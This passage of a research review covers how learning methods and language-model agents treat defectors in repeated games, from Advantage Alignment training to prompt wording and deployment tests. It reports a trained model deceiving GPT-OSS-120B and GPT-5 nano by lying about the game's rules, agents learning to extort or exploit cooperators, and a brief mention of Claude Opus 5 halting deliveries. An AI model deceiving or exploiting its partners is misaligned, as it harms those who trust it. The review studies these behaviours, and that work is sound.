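*COLA* (2022) describes a more basic flaw. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, even when the opponent is also using LOLA. Each then tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, behaviour that earlier researchers had called "arrogant". As a result, LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes that they should have kept. LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

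Opponent shaping gives an agent influence over a learner, but it does not necessarily make the agent cooperative, because the agent's reward determines how it uses that influence. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one language model to shape another. The naive model updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five games and saw a running count of all past outcomes, so it could learn which behaviour led to profitable changes in its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper steered the naive model towards play that it could exploit. In a cooperative version of the game, the same method raised both models' payoffs.

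### How Advantage Alignment works

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape an opponent. Their method uses the *advantage* of a move, which is how much better the player can expect to do after that move than it would on average from the same position. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces Alice's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

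A₁(t) + βδ × A₂(t) × [δA₁(t − 1) + δ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

A₂(t) is Bob's advantage in the same round. The bracket adds up how well Alice has been doing, with recent rounds counting most. The number β scales the whole added term, so β = 0 leaves only ordinary selfish training. The term's sign depends on how things have gone for Alice and on how the current move affects Bob.

| Alice's recent rounds | A move that helps Bob becomes | A move that hurts Bob becomes |
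|---|---|---|
| Better than average | more likely | less likely |
| Worse than average | less likely | more likely |

Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and Bob exploited Alice in the last round, giving her an advantage of −2. The bracket is then −1.8. If she now defects and his advantage is −2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × (−1.8) = 1.62, which reinforces her retaliation. If the last round had given her an advantage of +2, the same defection would add −1.62, and training would discourage it.

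The formula follows from assuming that Bob learns to maximise his own return and chooses moves with higher expected returns more often. If one of his moves was good for Alice, she benefits when he repeats it. He will repeat it more often if it tends to lead to good results for him, so she should treat him well afterwards. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA has an added term of the same kind. Their version takes much less computation because it does not have to simulate the opponent's learning.

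They also prove that the added term is zero when the two strategies already form a Nash equilibrium. This keeps the method from disrupting stable cooperation. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method can steer learners away from it only before they reach it.

Duque and colleagues trained small neural networks in 16-round games, and the resulting agents played much like tit for tat. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors could not exploit them.

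*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more than two players that adds the other players' advantages together. The bracketed term is still a single total of the agent's own past advantages and does not record which player caused them. As written, the formula encourages the agent to hurt every other player, even if only one has exploited it. The two-player results do not show whether this happens in practice.

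### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They estimated advantages by running a group of games with the same random events and comparing each game's total reward with the average of the others. In half the games, the model played against an earlier version of itself instead of the current one. Training used both players' rewards, but the finished model received only the information an ordinary player would have.

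The models played ten rounds of each of three games:

- **The prisoner's dilemma**, with the textbook payoffs.
- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know the values. Each player states how many it will keep, and if the requests exceed the supply, the items are divided in proportion to them.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Both send a message before making their requests, and the hands and requests are revealed afterwards.

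In Trust-and-Split, cooperating means telling the truth and leaving all the coins to the player who values them more. Each player then averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins equally and each averages 27.5. If the player with the losing hand makes a greedy request, it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50. Because that gain is small, grim trigger would deter greed even at a δ of about 0.2.

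Naive selfish training produced greedy models even when the temptation was not large. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands truthfully but then asked for every coin. In Split No-Comm, they asked for the maximum of every item, including items their partner valued more.

Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment agents with cooperators and defectors. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors were simple programs. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the researchers trained defectors on their own reward and cooperators on the sum of the players' rewards. The table gives average points per round over eight training runs, in the same order as the players in the first column.

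| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator, defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent, defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Cooperators trained on summed reward averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split when they played each other, almost the maximum, but they could not defend themselves against a defector. An honest player that asked for coins only when it had the winning hand would average 25 against an opponent that was always greedy. The trained cooperators got 17.5, so they gave away more than honesty required.

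The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors, scoring just over 1 point a round less than two defectors score against each other. Their retaliation also gave opponents a reason to cooperate, since in Trust-and-Split a cooperator scored 37.1 against them and a defector scored 30.0. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, they lost only the opening round.

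The agents did worse at not exploiting others. In Split No-Comm they scored 134 points against an unconditional cooperator that scored 102.7, and they also finished ahead in Trust-and-Split. Some of this gap probably comes from failed training runs, since two of the eight runs in each game ended at the payoff for constant greed. If the agents from those runs treated cooperators as the defectors did, the other six averaged about 43 points in Trust-and-Split to the cooperators' 44, so they did not exploit them. The same calculation for Split No-Comm still puts the agents ahead, by about 131 to 114. The formula allows this because the agent's own advantage remains part of its reward and an unconditional cooperator never punishes greed.

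A written instruction did not achieve the same result. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit for tat and explained what cooperation meant in each game. The model played tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

A fixed defector is an easy test because it doesn't adapt to exploit the agent. Piche and colleagues therefore froze one model and trained a second model against it to maximize only the second model's reward. Training would thus reward the second model for exploiting any weakness in how the frozen model played Trust-and-Split.

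Their first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 17 times as many parameters as the learner. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit it, partly by lying about the rules. When the learner held scissors and the larger model held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic, without considering that its partner might be deceiving it.

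GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, was vulnerable to the same treatment after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once, using about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in access fees. Both targets date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so the results do not show how easily a learner could deceive the strongest current models. Even so, they indicate that testing an agent only against opponents that do not adapt cannot establish that it is safe from exploitation.

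When the frozen model was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner ended up cooperating. This result, averaged over eight runs, is the best evidence that the agents' retaliation works as a deterrent, because the learner was free to look for any profitable deception and still earned the most by cooperating. The test covers only the strategies this learner could discover, and Piche and colleagues do not guarantee the same result against every possible opponent.

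### What the method depends on

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the training one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the average reward when two trained agents play each other, over three runs.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
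| Without comparison within groups of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the added term was necessary in all three games. Without it, the agents ended up greedy in every run. The two supporting techniques each mattered in one game, which suggests that a developer who moves to a new game may also need to solve new training problems.

The results also depend on β, the strength of the added term. If β is too small, agents learn to be greedy, as in ordinary training. If it is too large, an agent can raise the term by doing badly itself, because its own poor results and the harm to its opponent both count as negative, and their product is positive. Training then rewards a pair of agents for hurting each other. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably avoided greed, which ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in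 Trust-and-Split.

Even with these settings, two of eight runs typically failed. The failing models gradually stopped following the required format, and the training updates became unreliable. A developer can detect such a run from its rewards and discard it. A more serious problem is that all three runs failed on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from a different family, breaking down after about 400 steps and producing malformed text. The researchers used the same settings as for Qwen without adjusting them for Olmo, so it is unclear whether the method or the settings caused the failure.

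All the games had two players, and none included accidental moves. This omission matters because the trained agents play much like tit for tat, and two tit-for-tat players cannot sustain cooperation when moves sometimes go wrong. In one recorded game of Trust-and-Split, an agent retaliated against a greedy partner and cooperated again once the partner did. The agent can therefore forgive a partner that returns to cooperation first, but the game does not show what happens when each agent is retaliating for the other's defection.

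### Training against varied partners

Training may not need a special formula if the agent meets enough different partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against memory-one strategies whose five probabilities were drawn at random. It maximised only its own reward and was not told which kind of partner it had.

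The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two learning algorithms. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, and also when the researchers kept the varied partners but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. Varied partners therefore helped only when the agent had to work out its partner's strategy during the game.

To find the cause, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, since an agent that adjusts to its partner's behaviour will also adjust to unfair demands. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within single games and then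 in what they learned from one game to the next.

This explains why labels ruined the result. An agent that already knows its partner does not need to adapt during the game, so the other learner has nothing to influence. It also explains why, in the language-model experiments, agents without the added term became greedy even though half their opponents were earlier versions of the same model. Those opponents were probably too similar to one another to make adaptation worthwhile.

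Agents trained in this way retaliate, but they also learn to exploit. The best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to always defect, and many of the random strategies are nearly as forgiving. Two such agents cooperate because each can resist exploitation by the other, so a partner that cannot resist is unprotected. Whether the method works for language models is also an open question, although Weis and colleagues consider it promising because these models already adapt to what they read and learn from varied material.

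### When selfish learning loses

If selfish training gave developers an advantage, they would have little reason to use anything else. McAvoy and colleagues examined this by having learning rules compete instead of strategies, comparing selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. When the two players' payoffs are close, a player using this rule usually accepts a change of strategy that raises their joint payoff. When the payoffs are far apart, the player gives priority to changes that narrow the gap.

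The rule can lead a pair out of mutual defection, where two selfish learners get stuck. If both players always defect, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries some cooperation to raise the total. Its partner then earns more than it does, and to make the payoffs equal again, the fair learner makes its cooperation depend on the partner's. Once cooperation is the best reply to this strategy, a selfish partner learns to cooperate. Most simulated pairs with one fair and one selfish learner ended in mutual cooperation, even when the benefit of cooperation was small.

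Both objectives are necessary. A learner whose only objective was fairness reached equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness gave results about as bad as pairing two selfish learners, because neither player had a reason to concede first.

Whether selfish learning or the fair rule won depended on how long the players had to learn before success was measured. In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, selfish learning won if they had fewer than about 20 learning steps. Between 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start took over. Beyond 60, the fair rule spread even when only one player in a thousand began with it. A developer who compares training methods after a short trial could therefore mistakenly pick the selfish one.

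Selfish learning can survive in games where, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players already reach a high joint payoff and only divide it unfairly. This is because evolution in this model depends on average payoffs, not on how the players share them.

Selfish learning also fits human behaviour poorly. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski in which students played against extortionate and generous programs. Selfish learners should have become more cooperative against both. The students' cooperation rose from 31 percent at the start to 85 percent in the last three rounds against the strongly generous program, but only to 33 percent against the strongly extortionate one.

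For a cooperative agent, the fair rule has an advantage over the other training methods because it treats being ahead of the partner as just as much of a problem as being behind. It therefore discourages the agent from exploiting unconditional cooperators, even if they don't resist. But the agent needs to know its partner's payoffs as well as its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, a designer can read these from the payoff table, but a buyer's agent seldom knows how much a seller gains from a deal, and a seller that wants a larger share has a reason to understate that gain.

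## How language models treat defectors, and how instructions and settings change it

A company that deploys a general-purpose language model as an agent usually does not train it for repeated games, so how the agent treats a defector depends on the model's general training and on its instructions, which the company can change in a minute. Most models that researchers have tested stop cooperating as soon as an opponent exploits them. Their behavior in later rounds varies with the model, the prompt's wording and the setting.

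### Five models and their strategies

In the experiment where they found that Claude Sonnet 4 plays Forgiver, Pal and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 in each situation.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD (exploited) | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
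| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit for tat |

If the game never ends, all five are partner strategies. With a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round (δ = 0.99), only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama are still equilibria, though those of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini fail narrowly. Out of a million random memory-one opponents, about 2 percent earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against itself, and the share was smaller for GPT-5 and Gemini.

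A strategy can be close to equilibrium and still lose heavily to an opponent that never changes. Pal and colleagues did not play the models against a permanent defector, but the inferred strategies imply how such a match would go. The next table gives the long-run results with the textbook payoffs. Its last two columns use a second experiment, in which the researchers showed each model the last two rounds instead of only the last one.

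| Model | Cooperates (one round shown) | Defector's average | Cooperates (two rounds shown) | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 3.00 | 33% | 2.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 2.18 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.00 | 33% | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 2.72 | 67% | 3.67 |

With two rounds of history, Claude punishes for two rounds instead of one, which is enough to make constant defection unprofitable. Llama becomes easier to exploit because it now stops cooperating only after the opponent has exploited it twice in a row, so a permanent defector earns more than it would by cooperating.

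### Why Forgiver won the tournaments

Pal and colleagues also calculated the outcome of a tournament between the five inferred strategies for each of 15 neutrally worded versions of the game. Claude's strategy, which was Forgiver in almost all versions, won 12 of the tournaments when strategies also played against copies of themselves and 11 when they did not.

These victories provide little evidence about how to treat permanent defectors, because no permanent defectors competed. In the original version, the strategies of Claude, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama earned 3 points a round against one another. The ranking depended on how each responded to Gemini's occasional first-round defections, and the top two totals were 14.9793 and 14.9792.

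The result changed when some models defected. After the researchers added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always defected in the first round and rarely or never cooperated afterwards. Llama switched to grim trigger and won the tournament with 8.97 points over its five pairings. GPT-5, which still offered to cooperate after most rounds of mutual defection, scored 7.69, and the three defectors scored 6.78 each. If Llama had played Forgiver instead, the defectors would have won with about 8.75 points each, and Llama would have scored about 7.5.

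### What one added sentence does

The sentence about maximising points was one of nine that Pal and colleagues tried. The table gives the closest strategy for six of them.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
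| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

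An owner who wants a good result could easily write one of the first three sentences, but all three made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect always or nearly always. Such an agent loses the gains from cooperation with every reciprocator it meets, so telling it to maximise points lowers its score.

Instructions to behave well can stop models from defending themselves. When instructed not to exploit the other player, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in all 50 answers after being exploited, and GPT-5 did so in 30. They seem to have treated the ban on exploiting others as a ban on retaliating. The sentence about fair outcomes worked better. With it, four of the five models still retaliated in at least 47 of 50 answers, although Gemini almost never did. But all five cooperated again after mutual defection, so even the models that retaliated would let a permanent defector exploit them in about half of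 all rounds.

The desired behaviour is to cooperate with cooperators and to stop cooperating with an opponent that keeps defecting, but none of the nine sentences included instructions for both.

### Larger comparisons and newer models

Early tournaments suggested that each developer's models played in their own way. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered small models from OpenAI and Google alongside ten classic programs. Successful entrants gained copies in the next phase. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which greatly hurt their results in hostile conditions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which joined only the last of the seven tournaments, was the most willing to restore cooperation after being exploited. However, the pool contained no program that always defects,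 and the researchers ran each of the four main conditions only once.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, ten of which were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Across those ten, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

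The two extremes come from different tests. Nine frontier models, including Opus, played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. A model that reciprocates cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so its overall cooperation rate partly depends on its opponents. Its cooperation rate after each kind of opponent move is more informative.

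| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

At these rates and with the textbook payoffs, Opus would lose only about 0.05 points a round to a permanent defector. GPT-5 Nano would lose even less, but it also defects against almost everyone who cooperates with it. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger. These averages do not establish that, because a tit-for-tat player would also defect after every defection. A grudge-holder would keep defecting after its opponent had returned to cooperation, and the averages do not isolate that behavior.

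How often a developer's models cooperate can change greatly from one version to the next. The cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so model size may explain much of the fall. A company that changes versions therefore cannot assume that its agent will treat partners as before. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that Chinese models also differ from one laboratory to another.

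### When the model writes the strategy

A language model can also write a strategy in advance for a program to carry out. Richard Willis and colleagues introduced a test of this in 2025. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated it with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into code.

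One set of prompts used the language of game theory. Another described an everyday situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the model translated its strategy into the game afterwards. The table gives the average points per round when aggressive strategies played against cooperative ones, with the aggressive side's score first.

| Model | Game-theory wording | Everyday wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89, 1.89 | 1.92, 1.51 |
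| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24, 1.24 | 1.80, 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40, 2.40 | 1.97, 1.70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08, 1.07 | 2.40, 2.39 |

With game-theory wording, the cooperative strategies finished almost level with the aggressive ones, so they must have retaliated effectively. But three of the four models wrote cooperative strategies that aggressive ones could exploit when the wording was everyday. This matters for deployment because a company is more likely to give a model a description of a negotiation than a payoff table.

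Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and each run continued until one attitude had taken over. A third prompt style, which asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first answer, brought the number of combinations of model and prompt to 12. When the population started with four agents of each attitude and no errors, cooperative agents won most often in ten combinations and neutral agents in the other two. Aggressive agents won between 2 and 27 percent of runs, below the 33 percent expected by chance.

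Reversing 10 percent of moves at random helped the aggressive agents in all 12 combinations, and they won between 14 and 40 percent of runs. When they also started as eight of the 12 agents, they won between 52 and 77 percent, and in only three combinations did they exceed the 67 percent expected by chance from their starting share. The models' cooperative strategies can therefore resist a majority of aggressors, but errors weaken that resistance, probably by starting feuds between cooperators.

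Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by Willis's team, found worse outcomes for society with newer models. That study used hundreds of agents and a different process for spreading strategies, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Extortionate and generous partners

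Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models against extortionate and generous programs like those Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had used with students. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of four programs.

The students had cooperated 34 percentage points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, the gap was 53 points for Qwen3 8B, 33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Olmo 3 7B. Two models trained mainly to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, cooperated at nearly the same rate with both kinds of program on average. Llama cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

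A model gains nothing by resisting an extortioner whose strategy is fixed, as it was here, so a large gap is not always an advantage.

Qwen sometimes defected when cooperating would have earned it more points, because its written reasoning covered only one round and left out the opponent's next move. It took p as the chance that the opponent would cooperate and calculated an expected 3p points from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 from defecting, which is always higher.

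Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the game. Qwen's gap between generous and extortionate programs rose from 53 to 80 points. It now cooperated steadily with the generous programs and still quickly stopped cooperating with the extortionate ones. The reminder did not help the instruction-following model they tried. These models are much smaller than the ones companies usually choose for demanding work, so the experiment identifies a mistake to look for but doesn't show how common it is.

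### Permanent defectors in a group

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) told five of 104 language-model agents to always defect, and had the population play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for five rounds. Cooperation fell from 95.4 to 83.0 percent with GPT-5.5 as the model, and from 77.9 to 65.4 percent with GLM-4.7.

The cooperation rate fell partly because it includes the five agents that never cooperate. If all the cooperative moves came from the other 99 agents, their rate still fell from about 95 to 87 percent with GPT-5.5 and from about 78 to 69 percent with GLM-4.7.

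Some of the remaining fall in cooperation is justified retaliation. If every agent played every other, an ordinary agent would meet a defector in about 5 percent of its games. Retaliating in the last four of the five rounds in those games would lower its overall cooperation rate by about 4 percentage points. The other 4 or 5 points suggest that ordinary agents also cooperated less with one another. An agent's memory of a defector may have affected how it treated partners that had not defected, though the averages cannot confirm this.

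An agent can avoid such spillover only if it knows which partner defected. In another experiment by Jung and colleagues, five copies of a model played ten-round matches with one another without ever learning whom they were facing. They saw only total counts of cooperation and defection from earlier matches. When the researchers told two of the five copies to keep cooperating and resist retaliating, the other three cooperated more if the model was a reasoning model and less if it was an instruction-following model.

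Models also played a single round with strangers whose reputation scores they could see. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-following models 37 points more often. When the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice, cooperation rose by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-following models. When the choice was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with the highest possible score than against one with the second highest. A good reputation can therefore attract exploitation when the exploiter's own reputation is not at risk.

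None of these experiments varied whether a model believed its partner was a person or a program. That belief changed how students responded to extortion, so it may matter for models too.

### Known endings

In most experiments the models don't know which round is the last, but real contracts and projects often have a fixed end date, after which neither side can retaliate.

Pal and colleagues had their five models play one another for ten rounds. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, against every opponent. The others missed a gain of 2 points by cooperating with a faithful partner to the end, which is hardly a fault in an agent meant to be cooperative. They may not have connected the final round with a one-off game, since Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 answers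 when the researchers presented the game that way.

Later models differ sharply. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and more than 54 percent of ninth rounds, but in none of the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly all first rounds and 57 percent of last ones. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself. Claude's opponents included programs that defect, and a strict reciprocator would also have stopped cooperating with those, so the drop from nearly 100 percent does not mean that Claude betrayed cooperators.

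Claude models' good behaviour in the last round of a simple game may not carry over to a task where keeping an agreement costs money. In the catering experiment, Claude Opus 5 sometimes stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

### Delayed responses

Retaliation deters less when it arrives late. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Two copies of the same model played each other for a minute. Each could change its move every second, and each change took between 0 and 20 seconds to reach the other copy. The prompt described the delay and asked the agents to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

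Mutual cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. With a 5-second delay, one agent interpreted the lack of retaliation as patience and defected again. The researchers think longer delays led to fewer exchanges of retaliation, which would explain why cooperation partly recovered even though the temptation to defect was greater.

The recovery may not last in longer games. With a 20-second delay, retaliation takes effect at least 20 seconds after the defection does. The agents saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so by then the defection had disappeared from their history. A one-minute trial also allows few such exchanges. The experiment had only ten trials for each delay and gave both agents the same highly agreeable personality, so it shows most clearly that a short delay can lead even agreeable agents to exploit each other.

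### Changed stakes and expected length

Pal and colleagues varied the temptation to defect, x, from 1 to 9 points. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection earned each x. When only one player defected, the defector earned 10 + x and the cooperator earned 0. As x rose, Gemini's cooperative openings fell from 46 out of 50 to 5, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 to 24.

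Claude kept playing Forgiver at all of these values. When x is 9, a permanent defector would average 14 points a round against Forgiver, 4 more than it would by cooperating. The Forgiver player would average 4.5 points, half of what it could guarantee itself by always defecting.

Claude's strategy also did not change with the expected length of the game. It played Forgiver even when the prompt gave each round a 50 percent chance of being the last. With the textbook payoffs, a constant defector averages 3.67 points against Forgiver in such a game. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 returned to cooperation more often when the game was expected to last longer, in 43 of 50 answers when the chance of stopping was 1 percent and 9 of 50 when it was 50 percent.

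Models showed these changes when playing for points in a prompt. None of the experiments gave a model control over real money or exposed its owner to a real loss, and Affonso lists real economic stakes among the conditions still to be tested. An agent might become more cautious with its owner's money, or it might behave the same way regardless of the amount.

### Longer histories

More history does not always make a model better at dealing with defectors, as Llama's results with two rounds show. Pal and colleagues describe an older experiment by Nicoló Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 could see up to 100 rounds. Against a permanent defector, it began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50, despite its opponent's long record of defection.

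Much newer models may not make that mistake. But deployed agents often work from a summary instead of a full record, and none of these experiments compares the two. If a summary records only that relations with a partner have been poor, the agent could be unable to tell who defected first or whether the partner had offered to cooperate again.

### How much the prompt format matters

These experiments may measure prompts more than models, and the two results for Llama 3.3 70B support this concern. In the original experiment by Pal and colleagues, it cooperated in 99 percent of answers after the opponent had cooperated and 41 percent after a defection. In Affonso's games, the figures were 14 and 22 percent. The experiments differed in the games, the history shown, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, and whether the model could explain its choice, so it is impossible to tell which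 difference reversed the pattern.

Much smaller changes to the prompt can also alter a model's strategy. Mentioning a 1 percent chance of the game stopping moved Llama from generous tit for tat to grim trigger. Adding "Play like a pro" reduced how often Claude cooperated after exploiting the other player, from 50 of 50 answers to 5 of 50. Pal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models' apparent strategies differed between English and Vietnamese prompts.

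Repeating the same question does little to answer the objection, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic. Fifty identical replies show that the model is consistent on one wording, but it may behave differently on another. Even if the replies were a random sample, 50 out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 93 percent.

Some apparent defections may be formatting errors rather than deliberate choices. If the program records unreadable replies as defections, as in the 2026 audit *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a model that is bad at following the format may look less cooperative than it is.

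In all 15 neutral versions of the game, however, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every answer after the opponent had exploited them (750 answers per model). The versions differed in how readily the models cooperated again. The objection therefore applies more to claims about a model's forgiveness than to the claim that it retaliates at first. Instructions about how to treat others can still remove that first retaliation.

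### Tests that would predict behaviour in deployment

An agent's average cooperation rate poorly predicts how it will treat defectors, because a pushover and a good reciprocator can have the same rate if they face different opponents. An operator should test the agent in complete matches against several kinds of partner, using each kind to measure a different fault.

| Partner | What to measure |
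|---|---|
| Permanent defector | Points lost compared with always defecting |
| Opportunist that tries a defection | Whether its defections pay |
| Reciprocator that sometimes makes errors | Rounds needed to restore cooperation |
| Unconditional cooperator | How often the agent exploits it |
| Another copy of the agent | Whether cooperation survives errors |

The tests should use the deployed agent's exact model version, system prompt, memory and software. They should also include instructions a customer might write, especially ones about winning or maximising profit. The operator can then rewrite the scenario in several ways without changing the incentives. If the agent's losses to a permanent defector vary widely between rewrites, no single result is a reliable forecast.

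The operator should also change the incentives one at a time by announcing the last round, delaying the partner's replies, or hiding which partner made an earlier move. A good agent may behave differently across these conditions. For example, it should forgive less when the temptation to defect is larger or the game is expected to be shorter.

Even thorough prisoner's dilemma tests may not predict behaviour in other tasks. In Affonso's results, models that cooperated more also tended to show more trust in games about lending and returning money, but their cooperation rates did not predict their demands in bargaining. An operator who needs a negotiating agent should therefore test negotiation directly, with partners that break agreements as well as partners that keep them.

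The best check is for the operator to write down a prediction before a small real deployment and compare it with what happens. The operator could predict how much the agent will deliver to a customer that never pays, and how soon it will resume work after a payment that was late by mistake. None of these experiments included that comparison, so we still don't know how well a model's behavior in repeated games predicts its behavior in deployment.
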